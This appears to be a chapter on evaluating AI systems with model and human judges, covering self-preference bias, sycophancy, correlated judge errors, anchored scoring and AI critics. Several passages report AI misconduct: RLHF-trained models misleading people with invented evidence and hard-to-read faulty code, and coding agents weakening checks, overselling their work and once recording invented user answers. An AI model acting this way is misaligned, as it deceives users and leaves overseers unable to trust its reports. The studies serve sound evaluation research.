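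They applied this test to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen, Wei and colleagues, using 37,448 pairs in all. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half the findings lost statistical significance. GPT-4 gave its own inferior news summaries less support than other models' inferior summaries received from it. This undermines the claim that GPT-4 favoured its own summaries, but it doesn't test whether training a model to recognize its text increases self-preference.

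Some of the bias remained after the subtraction. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% on the mathematics problems and 62% on the factual questions, of which 20 and 19 percentage points remained, though from only 20 and 50 questions. The conclusions also held when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge. A judge that merely repeated its own mistake would have favoured those answers as much as its own, so repeating the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

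Chen, Wei and colleagues found that letting the judge reason before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference. When the experiment was repeated with the new control, reasoning helped some judges but seemed to make Qwen models favour their own outputs more.

The control may remove some of the favouritism along with the poor judging if the replacement answer comes from the judge's family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also gave extra credit to other models from their own family.

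### Why the figures are not interchangeable

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers need another estimate of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of a panel of three other models. It defined self-preference as the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate the panel gives it. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins, while Llama gave each side 50%. The panel gave Qwen 54.5%, which suggests that Qwen slightly underrated itself and Llama overrated itself, even though Qwen gave itself the higher win rate. These gaps are small for a sample of 500 prompts.

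This definition counts poor judging as bias. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a self-preference of 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A judge that flipped coins would choose the small model's answers half the time, so it would produce a similar figure if the panel preferred those answers only 8% of the time. In Roytburg and colleagues' test, the same small model showed a 49.8% preference for its own inferior answers, almost the same as for other models' inferior answers.

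The definition of self-preference also affects which models look worst. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models favour themselves less. Roytburg and colleagues found the reverse after subtracting the effect of poor judging. Among Qwen judges on AlpacaEval prompts, self-preference rose from 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared models' scores with human ratings. Three trained annotators rated each of 5,364 answers from nine models on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, and the same nine models also scored the answers. A regression predicted each judge's score from the human score, with an added term for the judge's own answers. That term was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and negative for Llama 3 8B. The effect was small, but it was as large as the 0.02-point difference between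 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could determine which of them ranks higher.

The human ratings were noisy, and noise makes a regression correct too little for quality. A strong model that rightly scores its own answers highly can then look biased. The results stayed similar when scores from other model families replaced the human ratings, which is somewhat reassuring. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that judges and people share all biases other than self-preference. If a judge favors long answers more than people do, and also writes long answers, its preference for length will appear as self-preference in the regression.

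Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked only at pairs of answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. In a test on difficult cases, this classification matched human judgments for 79.8% of pairs. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders and subtracted a baseline taken from pairs of other models' answers. The results ranged from −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine favoured others' answers.

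The baseline can't remove general preferences for style and length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. For each baseline pair, they name one answer as the target and count how often the judge chooses it in both orders. Each answer in a pair serves as the target once, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent. A judge that always chose the longer answer, and always wrote the longest one itself, would score 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 even if authorship had no effect on its choices. A score near zero can be equally misleading. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001 because it almost never chose the same answer in both orders.

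*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026) compared model judges with human voters and reported that the models prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. This is a relative difference, so the gap in percentage points depends on how often people choose those responses. If people chose a model's responses 30% of the time, the model would choose them 51% of the time, a gap of 21 points. If people chose them half the time, the gap would be 35 points. The comparison shows how far the judges depart from voters, who have biases of their own.

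| Study | What counts as self-preference | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | Choosing its own wrong answer over a right one | Answer key | 86% for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Extra probability for its own inferior answer over another model's | Mostly answer keys or model panels | 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics |
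| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Its own win rate minus the panel's | Three other models | 4.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct against Qwen |
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Extra score for its own answers at the same human rating | Human ratings | About 0.02, where most average scores were 0.90 to 1.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Choosing its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline | Two model judges | −0.229 to 0.307 |
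| Arena | How much more often it chooses its own answer than people do | Human votes | 70% more often |

The same bias can produce very different figures under these definitions. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 on the log-odds scale to its own answers and is otherwise unbiased. Against an equally good opponent, it chooses its own answer 62% of the time. An unbiased judge would do so 50% of the time, so the increase is 12 percentage points, or 24% in relative terms. If its own answer is wrong and worse than the opponent's by 2 on the same scale, it chooses its own 18% of the time, and only 6 of those 18 points come from the bias. Readers who see a self-preference of 6 reported for one judge and 24 for another can't tell which is more biased unless they know how each was measured.

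The safest judge is one from a different family than any of the systems being compared. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can repeat Roytburg and colleagues' substitution on a labelled sample of the actual task.

### People who prefer agreement

Human judges also have biases that repeating the judgment does not reveal. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They had GPT-4 label the features of the answers in 15,000 human comparisons, then used a regression to predict from those features which answer people preferred. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the best predictors, raising an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about six percentage points.

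"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" compared answers that endorsed one of 266 common misconceptions with answers that corrected it. A reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a correction that gave no explanation 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the endorsement higher than a correction that explained the mistake about 45% of the time. Human raters usually chose the correction with an explanation, but less often as the misconceptions became harder.

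Asking more people doesn't remove the bias toward agreement if they hold the same false belief. Asking the user who wrote the prompt can make it worse, even though that user is normally the best judge of what the prompt meant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Participants rated the flattering responses as higher in quality, although those responses left them less willing to repair the relationship. A judge with no stake in the conflict could help expose this bias.

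Training on human verdicts rewards q + b·f, and acquiring the feature may be easier for an assistant than improving its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is the method of training on human preferences described earlier). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. They checked answers from before and after preference training against known correct labels.

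People approved the model's answers more often after it was trained, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained model was better at defending wrong answers, for instance with invented or selective evidence. On the programming problems, it wrote faulty code that was harder to read and could pass the simple tests people tried.

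These people judged each answer as right or wrong, but people choosing between two answers after the same quick reading would favor the same persuasive errors. The study also shows why a bias check on the old version of an assistant doesn't cover the new one. The judges hadn't changed, but their error rate rose because training had shaped the answers to their weaknesses. Without correct labels, a developer could mistake the rising approval for progress. An evaluator needs new labels after each round of training, at least for a sample of answers.

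### What a panel of judges cancels

Several judges can outvote one judge's mistake only if the others don't make it too. Suppose two panels have judges who are each right on 70% of pairs. In the first panel, the judges' errors are independent. In the second, each judge is right 85% of the time on four fifths of the pairs, but on the remaining fifth a shared taste leads each judge to the wrong answer 90% of the time. Each judge's average accuracy is still 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 10% = 70%.

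| Number of judges | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

When judges share the taste, adding more of them can't raise accuracy above 80%, because it cancels only the errors they make independently. With nine judges, 29% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, whereas almost all would be right if the judges' errors were independent.

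Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss with nine models from seven families. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label from 100 human annotators served as the reference. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information as k correlated ones is

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

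where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. This is the design-effect formula, applied to judges instead of prompts. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On a pairwise task the nine judges were worth 2.0.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the main items, but its predicted accuracy was 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Giving more weight to better judges recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. The best single judge matched the panel on one dataset and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others, although Kohli identified that judge from the same labels used to score it, which gives the judge some advantage. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings,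 because a third of the items came from those on which the human annotators disagreed most.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs with reference labels. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across a larger set of frontier models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

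Frontier models' errors were only weakly correlated with those of weaker open models (0.07). Adding five open judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. Adding judges with independent errors helps only if those judges are accurate enough, and Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

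Counting each judge's vote as separate evidence can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In samples of 100 pairs from one part of the test, the difference was significant 79% of the time when votes were counted separately, but 52% of the time when each pair was treated as one observation, as with swapped verdicts. Treating each pair as one observation corrects the confidence interval but does not remove the judges' shared bias from the win rate.

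Shared errors also matter for the self-preference studies that use a panel of models as their standard. For one pair of systems, the three models on Chen, Wang and colleagues' panel agreed on 83% to 84% of answers, which the researchers took as evidence of reliability. In a separate check, the panel's verdicts matched human judgments 74% of the time. Human inconsistency probably explains part of that difference, but a preference that the three models share and people don't would also lower the panel's agreement with humans.

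Agreement between judges can't show how many errors they share, because judges also agree when they are right. Measuring the correlation of their errors requires reference labels for at least a sample of pairs. Hossain and colleagues also used a labelled sample to choose between majority voting and more complicated rules that give less weight to judges with shared errors. They ended up choosing majority voting for each of eight sets of factual claims labelled by people.

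## Relating a relative score to an absolute standard

Suppose an evaluator has removed every bias and finds that assistant A beats assistant B in 60% of comparisons. This doesn't show whether A is good enough to use. Say the assistants answer questions about medicine doses, and the judge always prefers a right answer to a wrong one but chooses at random when both are right or both are wrong. If f_A and f_B are the shares of their answers that are wrong, then

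A's win rate = 50% + (f_B − f_A) / 2

The win rate depends only on the difference between the two error rates, so very different pairs of assistants can produce the same figure.

| A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 60% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 95% | 60% |

A win rate can also exaggerate a trivial difference. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) shows two English translations of a Japanese passage about Hyogo prefecture. Both are accurate, but one has a comma where it needs "and", and a few stiff phrases such as "abundantly blessed by nature". Lin and Lensenmayer say that evaluators readily agree which is better, even if they would give the two different scores. A system that made one such slip in every translation could lose every comparison with a system that never did. The Bradley–Terry gap between them would then be infinite, although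 the slips would not matter to a reader who only wanted the facts.

Direct scores can show how much such losses matter. In a separate test, a model judge graded 200 translations from each of several systems on a scale from 1 to 5, where a score of 3 or higher meant that the main idea came across. LFM2-350M-ENJP-MT, a very small translation model, scored at least 3 on 87.5% of its translations, and GPT-4o did so on 99.5%. Lin and Lensenmayer describe small models like this one as "correct but worse" and report that they rank low in comparisons. But the other 12.5% of the small model's translations had errors that severely affected comprehension, compared with 0.5% of GPT-4o's. A win rate would count a loss caused by one of these errors the same as a loss caused by stiff but harmless wording.

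A rating can rise while the system stays the same, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary and the unit depends on the judges. Suppose A always gets 20% of its answers wrong. Against opponents that get 30% wrong, it wins 55% of comparisons. If weaker opponents join and the opponents' average error rate rises to 50%, A wins 65%. Removing careless judges can also raise its win rate.

### One failure in a thousand answers

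Suppose A and B are equally good, except that A fails severely once in 10,000 answers and B once in 1,000. The judge notices every severe failure and chooses the other answer. A's win rate, by the formula above, is 50% + (0.1% − 0.01%) / 2, or 50.045%. B fails severely ten times as often as A, yet A leads by only 0.3 Elo points.

Near 50%, the 95% interval for a win rate based on n comparisons extends 0.98/√n in each direction. To reduce that margin to 0.045 percentage points, the evaluator needs (0.98 / 0.00045)² comparisons, or about 4.7 million. Even then, if the true win rate were 50.045%, the interval would exclude 50% only about half the time, because the observed win rate is as likely to fall below the true one as above it.

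Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from pairs in which neither assistant fails, where the judge picks a winner at random. If the judge called those pairs ties, about 5,200 comparisons would be enough. But to do that, the judge would in effect have to label failures, and real judges seldom declare ties.

Labelling 10,000 answers from each assistant would find about 10 severe failures from B and 1 from A. If the two assistants failed equally often, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.2% of the time. The labels also give a failure rate for each assistant. For B, 10 failures give a 95% interval of about 5 to 18 per 10,000 answers. A developer who expects a million requests a day can then estimate the number of severe failures per day, which is impossible from a win rate alone.

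Measuring rare failures also requires very accurate labels. If the labelling judge wrongly flags 0.5% of sound answers, it adds about 50 false alarms to each assistant's count. The totals become 60 and 51, and the tenfold difference almost disappears. A person can fix this by reading the 111 flagged answers instead of all 20,000. To find out how many failures the judge misses, the evaluator can plant known failures among the answers and count how many the judge flags.

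### Severe failures in real coding sessions

In at least one public dataset, coding agents, which edit files and run commands for programmers, have severe failures more than once per thousand sessions. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers 8,600 sessions from the public collection SWE-chat and from the research lab's own work. Claude Opus 5 read the transcripts and used written rules to record whether the agent had oversold its work or weakened a check on it. It also marked the severe cases, including one in which an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool, received only empty replies, and recorded invented answers as the user's decisions.

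| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce's sessions, all cases | Transluce's sessions, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening a check | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling the work | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Even at these higher rates, comparisons are an inefficient way to measure failures. Suppose a new agent halves the severe rate from 1.9% to 0.95% and is otherwise no better. If judges read the full transcripts and notice every case, its win rate against the old agent rises by less than half a percentage point. A confidence interval narrow enough to detect that rise requires about 43,000 comparisons. By the same calculation, labelling about 1,200 sessions from each agent would be enough to detect the drop in the severe rate.

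The rates also depend heavily on whose sessions the evaluator samples. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of weakening a check, almost half the total. Transluce suggests that this user's projects may have had explicit review rules that the agents could break. Without those 41 cases, the rate would be about 1.1%. An interval for the rate should therefore treat each user as a cluster, and a fair comparison of two agents would give both the same tasks.

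Transluce checked its judge against a small set of hand-labelled transcripts and, while refining the rules, had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against the severe verdicts, but it does not give an error rate for the final judge. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured their judge's errors in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study of 20,574 sessions that also drew on SWE-chat. They had GPT-5.4 list every episode in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass by the same model discarded 46% of the 29,896 episodes. Some described conduct the developer had not minded, and others blamed the agent for things the log could not show. If most of the discarded episodes were false alarms, the first pass counted nearly twice as many episodes as there were.

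Two experts then read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. The severity labels were much less accurate. In a sample of 100, the model's label matched the label the experts agreed on 64% of the time, and the experts had initially agreed with each other on 71%. On this evidence, a model judge can count complaints fairly well, but people should read the cases it labels severe and some of those it doesn't. The method also misses any failure the developer never noticed, so an agent that hid its mistakes well would look better than one that admitted them.

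### Frozen sets and labelled anchors

An evaluator can remove the effect of a changing pool by always comparing new systems with the same opponents. JP-TL-Bench, a test of translation between Japanese and English, uses a fixed set of 20 models. Lin and Lensenmayer chose them from nearly 200 so that their win rates would be spread fairly evenly from about 2% to 96%. Each new system translates 70 texts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compares each translation with those of the 20 models. This takes 1,400 comparisons and costs about $7.

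To score a new system, Lin and Lensenmayer combine its results with the stored comparisons among the anchors and fit a Bradley–Terry model. They leave out all other new systems, so a later arrival can't change an earlier score. They then convert the fitted strength u to a number between 0 and 10:

score = 10 / (1 + e^−(u − ū))

Here ū is the average strength of the 20 anchors and the new system. A score of 5 means only that the system is average for this set, even though the result looks like a mark out of ten. Equal gaps in score also don't mean equal gaps in strength. The top two anchors score 9.94 and 9.89, which implies that the first beats the second about 65% of the time. In the middle of the table, a much larger gap, between 5.12 and 4.67, implies a win rate of only 54%.

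The frozen set also becomes less useful as systems improve. Preview versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro both score 9.99 on translation into Japanese and win more than 97% of their comparisons, so comparisons with the anchors barely distinguish the two. Adding stronger anchors would help, but scores from a new major version of the set would not be directly comparable with old scores. Scores also depend on the judge, its instructions and the fitting software. Gemini 2.5 Flash is itself one of the anchors, which creates a risk of self-preference.

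Freezing the anchors keeps the scale steady, but only reference labels can connect it to a standard. Suppose professional translators label a sample of each anchor's translations as acceptable or unacceptable. The evaluator can then fit a curve that predicts the share of acceptable translations from a system's Elo score s:

share acceptable = 1 / (1 + e^−((s − c)/t))

The number c is the score at which half the translations are acceptable, and t controls how gradually the share of acceptable translations rises with the score. If c is 1,000 and t is 50, the share reaches 95% at a score of 1,147, so a developer who requires 95% would set the pass mark there.

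This assumes that two systems with the same score produce acceptable translations equally often, which can be false if one is erratic. A system that translates nine texts in ten very well and the tenth unacceptably could win 90% of its comparisons with a plain anchor that is always acceptable. It would then score 382 points higher than the anchor, despite producing acceptable translations less often. The evaluator can test the curve on labelled systems that were not used to fit it, including some erratic ones.

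In a simpler design, an expert chooses one anchor answer for each prompt, an answer that only just meets the standard. A system's win rate against these anchors is not its pass rate, because a system whose answers were all exactly as good as the anchors would pass every time but win only half its comparisons. The evaluator should therefore ask whether the system's answer is at least as good as the anchor.

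The "both are bad" button on Arena works without anchors, but its results are hard to convert into a failure rate. Suppose two equally good systems receive "both are bad" on 16% of prompts. If they fail independently, each fails on 40% of prompts, because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they always fail on the same prompts, each fails on only 16%. Asking voters to label each answer separately would measure each system's failure rate directly. Voters' standards can also change, as they seem to have done on Arena.

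### Carrying exam standards from year to year

Exam boards have tested anchors more thoroughly than AI evaluators have. This year's exam may be harder than last year's, so a grade that required 60 marks then might require only 57 now. In England, boards set these grade boundaries mainly by assuming that groups of students with similar earlier results should get similar grades. That makes it hard to recognize a real improvement in teaching. Ofqual, the exam regulator, therefore tested whether experts could keep the standard the same from year to year by comparing students' work.

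*Improving awarding*, by Curcin, Howard and colleagues, reports pilots from 2018 and 2019 in English language, English literature, psychology and media studies. Judges compared students' scripts from two years without seeing the marks, and had to allow for any difference in difficulty between the exam papers. A statistical model then placed all the scripts on one scale, and a line for each year related the scripts' marks to their scores on that scale. If last year's grade boundary was 60 marks, and 57 marks this year correspond to the same score, this year's boundary is set at 57. Last year's scripts serve as the anchors because their grades are known.

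The researchers also tried using only scripts with marks close to the boundary. This failed to produce a convincing scale and gave some implausible boundaries, probably because such scripts are hard to rank. To avoid the same problem, an AI evaluator should include anchors well above and well below the pass mark.

*A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement* (Benton, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes 13 further pilots by the exam board OCR. The method estimated the overall difference in difficulty between two papers to within about 4% of the total marks (about 3 marks on an 80-mark paper), and individual boundaries to within about 5% (about 4 marks). None of the 36 actual boundaries in these pilots had moved by more than 3 marks, so the margin of error was about as large as the biggest change.

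The board's designs in which most scripts appeared only once took about 30 hours of judging per study. Designs with repeated comparisons took between 46 and 139 hours and were no more precise. In autumn 2020, when the pandemic had left it without the usual statistics, the board used the quicker design to help set live grade boundaries on seven papers. Benton and colleagues caution that agreement with official boundaries shows only that a result is plausible, because the official boundaries may be wrong.

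*Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), also from Ofqual, avoids that problem. Its 17 exercises used tests whose relative difficulty Ofqual already knew, because thousands of students had taken overlapping sets of questions. In English, the average error was less than 1 mark out of 25. In mathematics, it was about 1 mark out of 50 with repeated comparisons and nearly 2 with the cheaper design. When Ofqual repeated the exercises with other judges and scripts, the results differed by about 1 mark on average.

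The tests barely differed in difficulty, so these small errors are less impressive than they look. Leaving every boundary unchanged would have been about right in English and wrong by at most about 2 marks in mathematics. The few mathematics cases where difficulty differed by more than 1.5 marks are a better test of the judges. When the new test was easier, the boundary should have gone up, but the comparisons moved it down. When the new test was harder, the cheaper design showed no clear bias, while the design with repeated comparisons adjusted too little. Judges who have to allow for difficulty may therefore do it badly. AI evaluators can avoid this problem by giving the anchors and the new systems the same prompts.

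### Do judges treat anchors and new outputs alike?

An anchor can keep a standard fixed only if judges apply the same criteria to it as to new outputs. They may not if the anchors are written in an outdated style, or if people wrote the anchors and models wrote the new outputs. Suppose a judge gives every new output a bonus of 0.5 on the log-odds scale for its modern style, which is worth 87 Elo points. In the translation example, a new system that appears to reach the pass mark of 1,147 should score 1,060, where 77% of translations are acceptable instead of 95%. Comparing new systems with each other would not reveal the error, because they all receive the same bonus.

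Curcin and colleagues checked whether comparisons between years were less consistent than comparisons within a year, and found no worrying difference in the English language pilots. This check can show whether judges find scripts from different years hard to compare, but it can't detect a bias that favours every newer script by the same amount, because the model would give all those scripts higher scores and fit the judgements just as well.

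A better check is to mix new outputs with anchors, have experts label them without knowing which is which, and compare the two groups at the same score. In the translation example, 100 labelled outputs from the new system would give a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 85% acceptable, below the 95% the pass mark requires. Rewriting some anchors in the newer style, as in the formatting experiments, would show whether style explains part of the bonus.

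The anchors' labels can also be wrong. *How are standard-maintaining activities based on Comparative Judgement affected by mismarking* (Williamson, 2022) examines this risk for exam scripts with the wrong marks. If experts are too generous to the anchors, the pass mark will be too low for every later system. A second group of experts can relabel a sample, but they may share the first group's leniency, so both groups need a written standard.

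| Method | What it assumes | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen comparison set | The judge and its instructions stay the same, and the anchors cover the range of new systems | Judge some of the stored pairs again, and see whether new systems win nearly every comparison |
| Anchors with reference labels | The labels are right, and judges treat anchors and new outputs alike | Have experts label anchors and new outputs together without knowing which are which |
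| Pass mark on the scale | Systems with the same score are acceptable equally often | Compare predicted and labelled pass rates for systems left out of the fit |
| "Both are bad" votes | Voters keep the same standard and use the button whenever both answers fail | Show old pairs again, and ask some voters to label each answer separately |

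## Comparing AI critics: preferred criticism and useful criticism

The overseer is the person or model that decides whether to accept an output. A critic is useful if the overseer judges the output more accurately after reading its criticism. An evaluator can compare critics in four ways, and only the last measures this usefulness directly.

| Measure | The evaluator's question | What it requires |
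|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which of two critiques is better? | A judge |
| Recall | What share of the real faults does the critic find? | Outputs with known faults |
| Precision | What share of the faults it reports are real? | Someone who can check each report |
| Gain in accuracy | How much more often does the overseer reach the right verdict with the critic's help? | Outputs with reference labels, judged with and without help |

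### Two critics and a hundred programs

Suppose 50 programs are faulty and 50 are sound. Critic X reports a fault in 45 of the faulty programs and 30 of the sound ones. Critic Y reports a fault in 35 of the faulty programs and 5 of the sound ones. Assume that every report on a faulty program names the real fault. X's recall is 90% and Y's is 70%, but only 60% of X's reports are right (45 of 75), compared with 87.5% of Y's (35 of 40).

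A judge compares the two critics' reviews of each program but can't tell whether a reported fault is real. A review that names a fault will probably look more thorough than one that approves the program. If X flags every program that Y flags, it also flags 35 that Y approves, of which 10 are faulty and 25 are sound. The judge prefers X on all 35 and calls the rest ties, so X's win rate is 67.5%, counting each tie as half a win. A judge who could check the reports would prefer X on the 10 faulty programs and Y on the 25 sound ones, which would lower X's win rate to 42.5%.

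Which critic helps more depends on what the overseer does with the reports. An overseer who rejects every flagged program and accepts the rest is right about 65 programs with X and 80 with Y. One who investigates every report and always recognizes the false ones is right about 95 with X and 85 with Y. If the overseer recognizes a share v of the false reports, and never dismisses a real one, the numbers of correct verdicts are

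with X: 65 + 30v

with Y: 80 + 5v

The two are equal when v is 0.6, so X is the better critic only for overseers who recognize more than 60% of its false reports. But people mostly want critics for work they find hard to check, where v is likely to be low. X also gives the overseer nearly twice as many reports to investigate.

A missed fault and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. If the overseer follows every report, X lets through 10 fewer faulty programs than Y and rejects 25 more sound ones. X is therefore the better choice if a missed fault does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it easily could in software that controls a medical pump. For a script someone will run once and delete, Y is probably better.

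The break-even point is much higher when faults are rare. Suppose only 50 programs in 1,000 are faulty, and each critic flags the same proportions of faulty and sound programs as before. X now reports 45 real faults and 570 false ones, and Y reports 35 and 95. Precision falls to 7% for X and 27% for Y, and a miss must be more than 47.5 times as harmful as a false alarm for X to be the better choice. An evaluation in which most programs are faulty therefore overstates how useful a critic that flags everything would be when faults are rare.

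One model can behave like either critic, depending on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, judge research proposals that experts had labelled as either more sound or less sound. With a standard prompt, it recognized every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a harsher prompt, it recognized 74.4% of the sound proposals and 55.6% of the weak ones. An evaluator who tests two critics with one prompt each may be measuring how strict the prompts are, and should compare the critics' recall at similar false-alarm rates.

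### Planted flaws in summaries

To test whether criticism helps people, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In a typical case, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

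One study asked people to list every flaw they could find in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt or edit. People who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They also rated the model's summaries lower, averaging 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 among people working alone.

Lower ratings could mean that people judged better or that they believed false criticism. To find out which, Saunders and colleagues used summaries in which the writer had planted a subtle flaw. The writers then checked whether other people had found it. People who saw AI criticism found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people who did not. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 95% interval for the 18-point gain runs from about 4 to 32 points.

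The writers also judged whether each of the other criticisms was valid. They accepted 73% of those made without the model's help and 71% of those made with it, while the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help. The help therefore improved recall with almost no loss of precision. The writers may have been too strict because they were judging criticism of their own work, but probably to a similar degree in both conditions. Every summary in this test had a flaw, so the test can't measure how often the model's help would turn someone against a good summary.

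Saunders and colleagues first tried to measure the benefit of critiques on a comparison-based task, but found it harder to work with than a task of listing flaws. With the second task, they could check the listed flaws against the planted ones.

The researchers also tested whether critiques helped a model revise its answers. They compared revisions made after reading a critique with revisions made without one, because a second attempt may be better even if the critique is worthless. With the largest models, revisions guided by a critique seemed to beat unguided ones, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Writing eight unguided revisions and keeping the best may have worked better still. The results were noisy, and small models gained little or nothing from revising at all.

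When a program can check the answers, an evaluator can count corrected answers instead of asking which version people prefer. The test should include answers that were already right. Suppose a critic's comments lead a model to fix 20 of 50 wrong answers and spoil 15 of 50 right ones. Accuracy rises only from 50% to 55%, but a test of only the wrong answers would show a 40% correction rate and miss the 15 spoiled answers.

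A critic's recall can also understate what the underlying model can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models recognized flawed answers with how well they explained the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities closed as the models grew, which suggests that the larger models still failed to put into words some of the problems they could detect. An evaluator can easily ask a critic for a yes-or-no verdict alongside its written criticism and check whether the two match.

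### CriticGPT and its false alarms

CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 model for reviewing code, came from the same line of work. McAleese and colleagues trained it on contractors' ratings of critiques, using much the same method as for ChatGPT. They tested it on planted bugs and natural ones. Contractors planted bugs by editing code that ChatGPT had written, and were asked to make each bug subtle enough that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which contractors had noticed while rating its answers.

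Neither set represents all the bugs a critic would face. The planted bugs were more serious on average and harder for people to find, but they weren't typical of the mistakes models make. The natural bugs were real model mistakes, but the set includes only those that a person had already caught. Recall on that set is therefore weak evidence of how well a critic finds the bugs people overlook, which are the ones they most need help finding.

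Contractors preferred the models' critiques to those written by other contractors more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. McAleese and colleagues don't regard them as the best reviewers available, but OpenAI used the contractors' judgments to train its models.

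Judges preferred the models' critiques to the contractors', and the models caught more bugs, but their critiques also contained far more invented bugs and trivial complaints. CriticGPT produced fewer of these than ChatGPT. The instructions told judges to reward accuracy and concision and to mark down nitpicking. Judges also saw a description of the known bug, which made it easy to recognize a critique that found it but didn't help with the critique's other complaints, which they had to check against the code.

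Judges agreed with each other more when they had such a description. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both test sets when GPT-4 was the judge. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the less consistent ratings of unmodified code produced a worse reward model. Known bugs can therefore help in training a critic as well as in evaluating it.

The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and the more likely it is to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues built a way to adjust this balance without retraining. The system writes 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

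reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticized

A larger λ favours longer critiques. Four settings gave averages of two to five criticized passages, and the researchers normally used the one that gave four. They say they don't know which setting is best for training an assistant. To find out, they would have needed a separate set of training data for each setting, which was too expensive to collect.

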